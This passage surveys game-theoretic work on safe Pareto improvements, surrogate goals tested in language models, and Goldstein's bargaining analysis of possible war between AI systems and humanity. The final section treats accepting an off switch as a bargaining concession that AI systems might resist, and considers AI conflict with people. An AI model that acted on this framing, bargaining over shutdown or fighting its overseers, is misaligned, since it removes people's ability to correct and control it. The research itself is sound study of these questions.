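Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe an agreement for a version of Chicken in which player 2 can also concede. If it concedes, player 1 gets 8 and player 2 gets 0. Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so it would never concede in ordinary play. Before the game, the players agree to each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and a binding contract turns what they wrote into actions and payments. If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3, which leaves player 1 with 5 and player 2 with 3. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve. The table shows player 1's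 payoff first.

| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Only player 1 dares** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Only player 2 dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This change does not affect which choice is better against any given opponent, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players will choose as before. Both can then accept the contract even if each expects to win.

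A contract of this type cannot improve the running hawk-dove example. When the players share or one yields, they already divide the whole prize of 6, so the contract cannot raise one player's payoff without lowering the other's. A change of scale that leaves the payoffs of 0, 3 and 6 unchanged must also leave the fighting payoff of −2 unchanged.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that selling a bet to an outsider can overcome this limit in almost any game that is not strictly zero-sum or constant-sum. In the running game, the players could agree that whenever both choose Hawk, they will share and then pay the outsider 5 each, which leaves them with −2 each, as before. If the outsider expects both to choose Hawk 36% of the time, this promise is worth 0.36 × 10 = 3.6 to the outsider. The outsider could therefore pay each player 1.8 in advance, raising their average payoff from 1.2 to 3. But once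 the players have sold the bet, they would gain by secretly agreeing to avoid the outcome in which they must pay, so the outsider would need some protection against collusion.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal makes threats less harmful by giving an agent something extra to care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017.

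*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob instructs his AI agent to treat a threat by Alice to burn $100 of her own money as seriously as the threat to run the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success. If Bob's agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

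Alice must believe that the agent cares about the burned money. She also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat if the agent treats both threats alike. Bob could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of hostile advertising, but this could backfire if Alice doesn't know about the surrogate goal and makes that threat anyway.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such an instruction. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat. The model was supposed to give in to the burning threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly, but fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked much better.

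A three-step procedure did almost as well. The model had to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the equivalent ordinary threat, and respond to the translation in a fresh conversation. That conversation did not mention surrogate goals, so the model could not dismiss the threat as harmless. This method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn without any threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuned models.

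The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all several generations old. They could only give in or refuse, and no second agent chose which threat to make. The experiment therefore shows that a model can imitate its usual response to threats, but it doesn't show that a real threatener would switch to the harmless threat.

### Would agents accept these arrangements?

An improvement that is safe when strategies stay the same may be unsafe if agents adjust to it. Suppose an arrangement in the running game replaces every fight, worth −2 to each side, with an outcome worth 0 to each. If 60% of agents remain Hawks, the average payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.92. But Hawks now earn 2.4 and Doves 1.2, so if agents can adapt, Hawks spread until every agent is a Hawk and gets 0, less than the original average of 1.2.

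DiGiovanni therefore proposes that an agent should join an arrangement only if the other side demands the same as it would have if the agent had refused. He calls this condition participation independence. A stricter version requires the other side to demand no more than if it had known in advance that the agent would refuse. The other side might demand 60% of a prize from everyone because it expects most rivals to join. It would then meet the first condition but fail the second. Both conditions are hard to verify because they depend on what the other side would have done in different circumstances.

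Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which recreates the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solved this with programs that list the settlements they would accept if their original demands clash, and that adjust this list in response to the other program's. Under certain assumptions, an agent never does worse by including settlements that guarantee each side at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. That payoff is 1 each instead of 0 in the scheduling example. In the running game it is 0 instead of −2, so the agents avoid the losses from fighting but are not guaranteed any of the prize.

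The proof assumes that agents choose their programs simultaneously and do not expect rivals to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni now thinks the algorithm needs changing, because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists another obstacle: an agent may refuse an improvement to appear aggressive.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to adopt safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks early decisions could prevent this. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed the people who could give approval, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. He has also informally observed that current models mostly reason poorly about these ideas, even when given substantial background.

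### War between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human-level power. Much stronger systems would lose so little by fighting that the model would no longer be useful. Goldstein argues that the two sides would probably disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there are no earlier wars of this kind to compare. People might also refuse to bargain at all if they assume that AI systems can never be more than tools.

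Rapid growth in AI capabilities would create the same problem as the rising rival above. Some bargains would also shift power themselves. Accepting an off switch would make AI systems weaker, and permission to improve themselves would make them stronger, so neither side could easily trust the other to keep the original terms.

Goldstein adds that people limit wars with distinctions that matter to both sides, such as those between soldiers and civilians or between territories. An AI system may have no civilians or cities to protect, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. He suggests measuring capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and perhaps giving AI systems a territory of their own.

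Remedies that depend on reading code would work in only one direction between people and AI systems. People might learn to inspect an AI system and verify its commitments, but they could not let it inspect their minds in return. They would have to make their promises credible through laws and institutions, which later governments could change.
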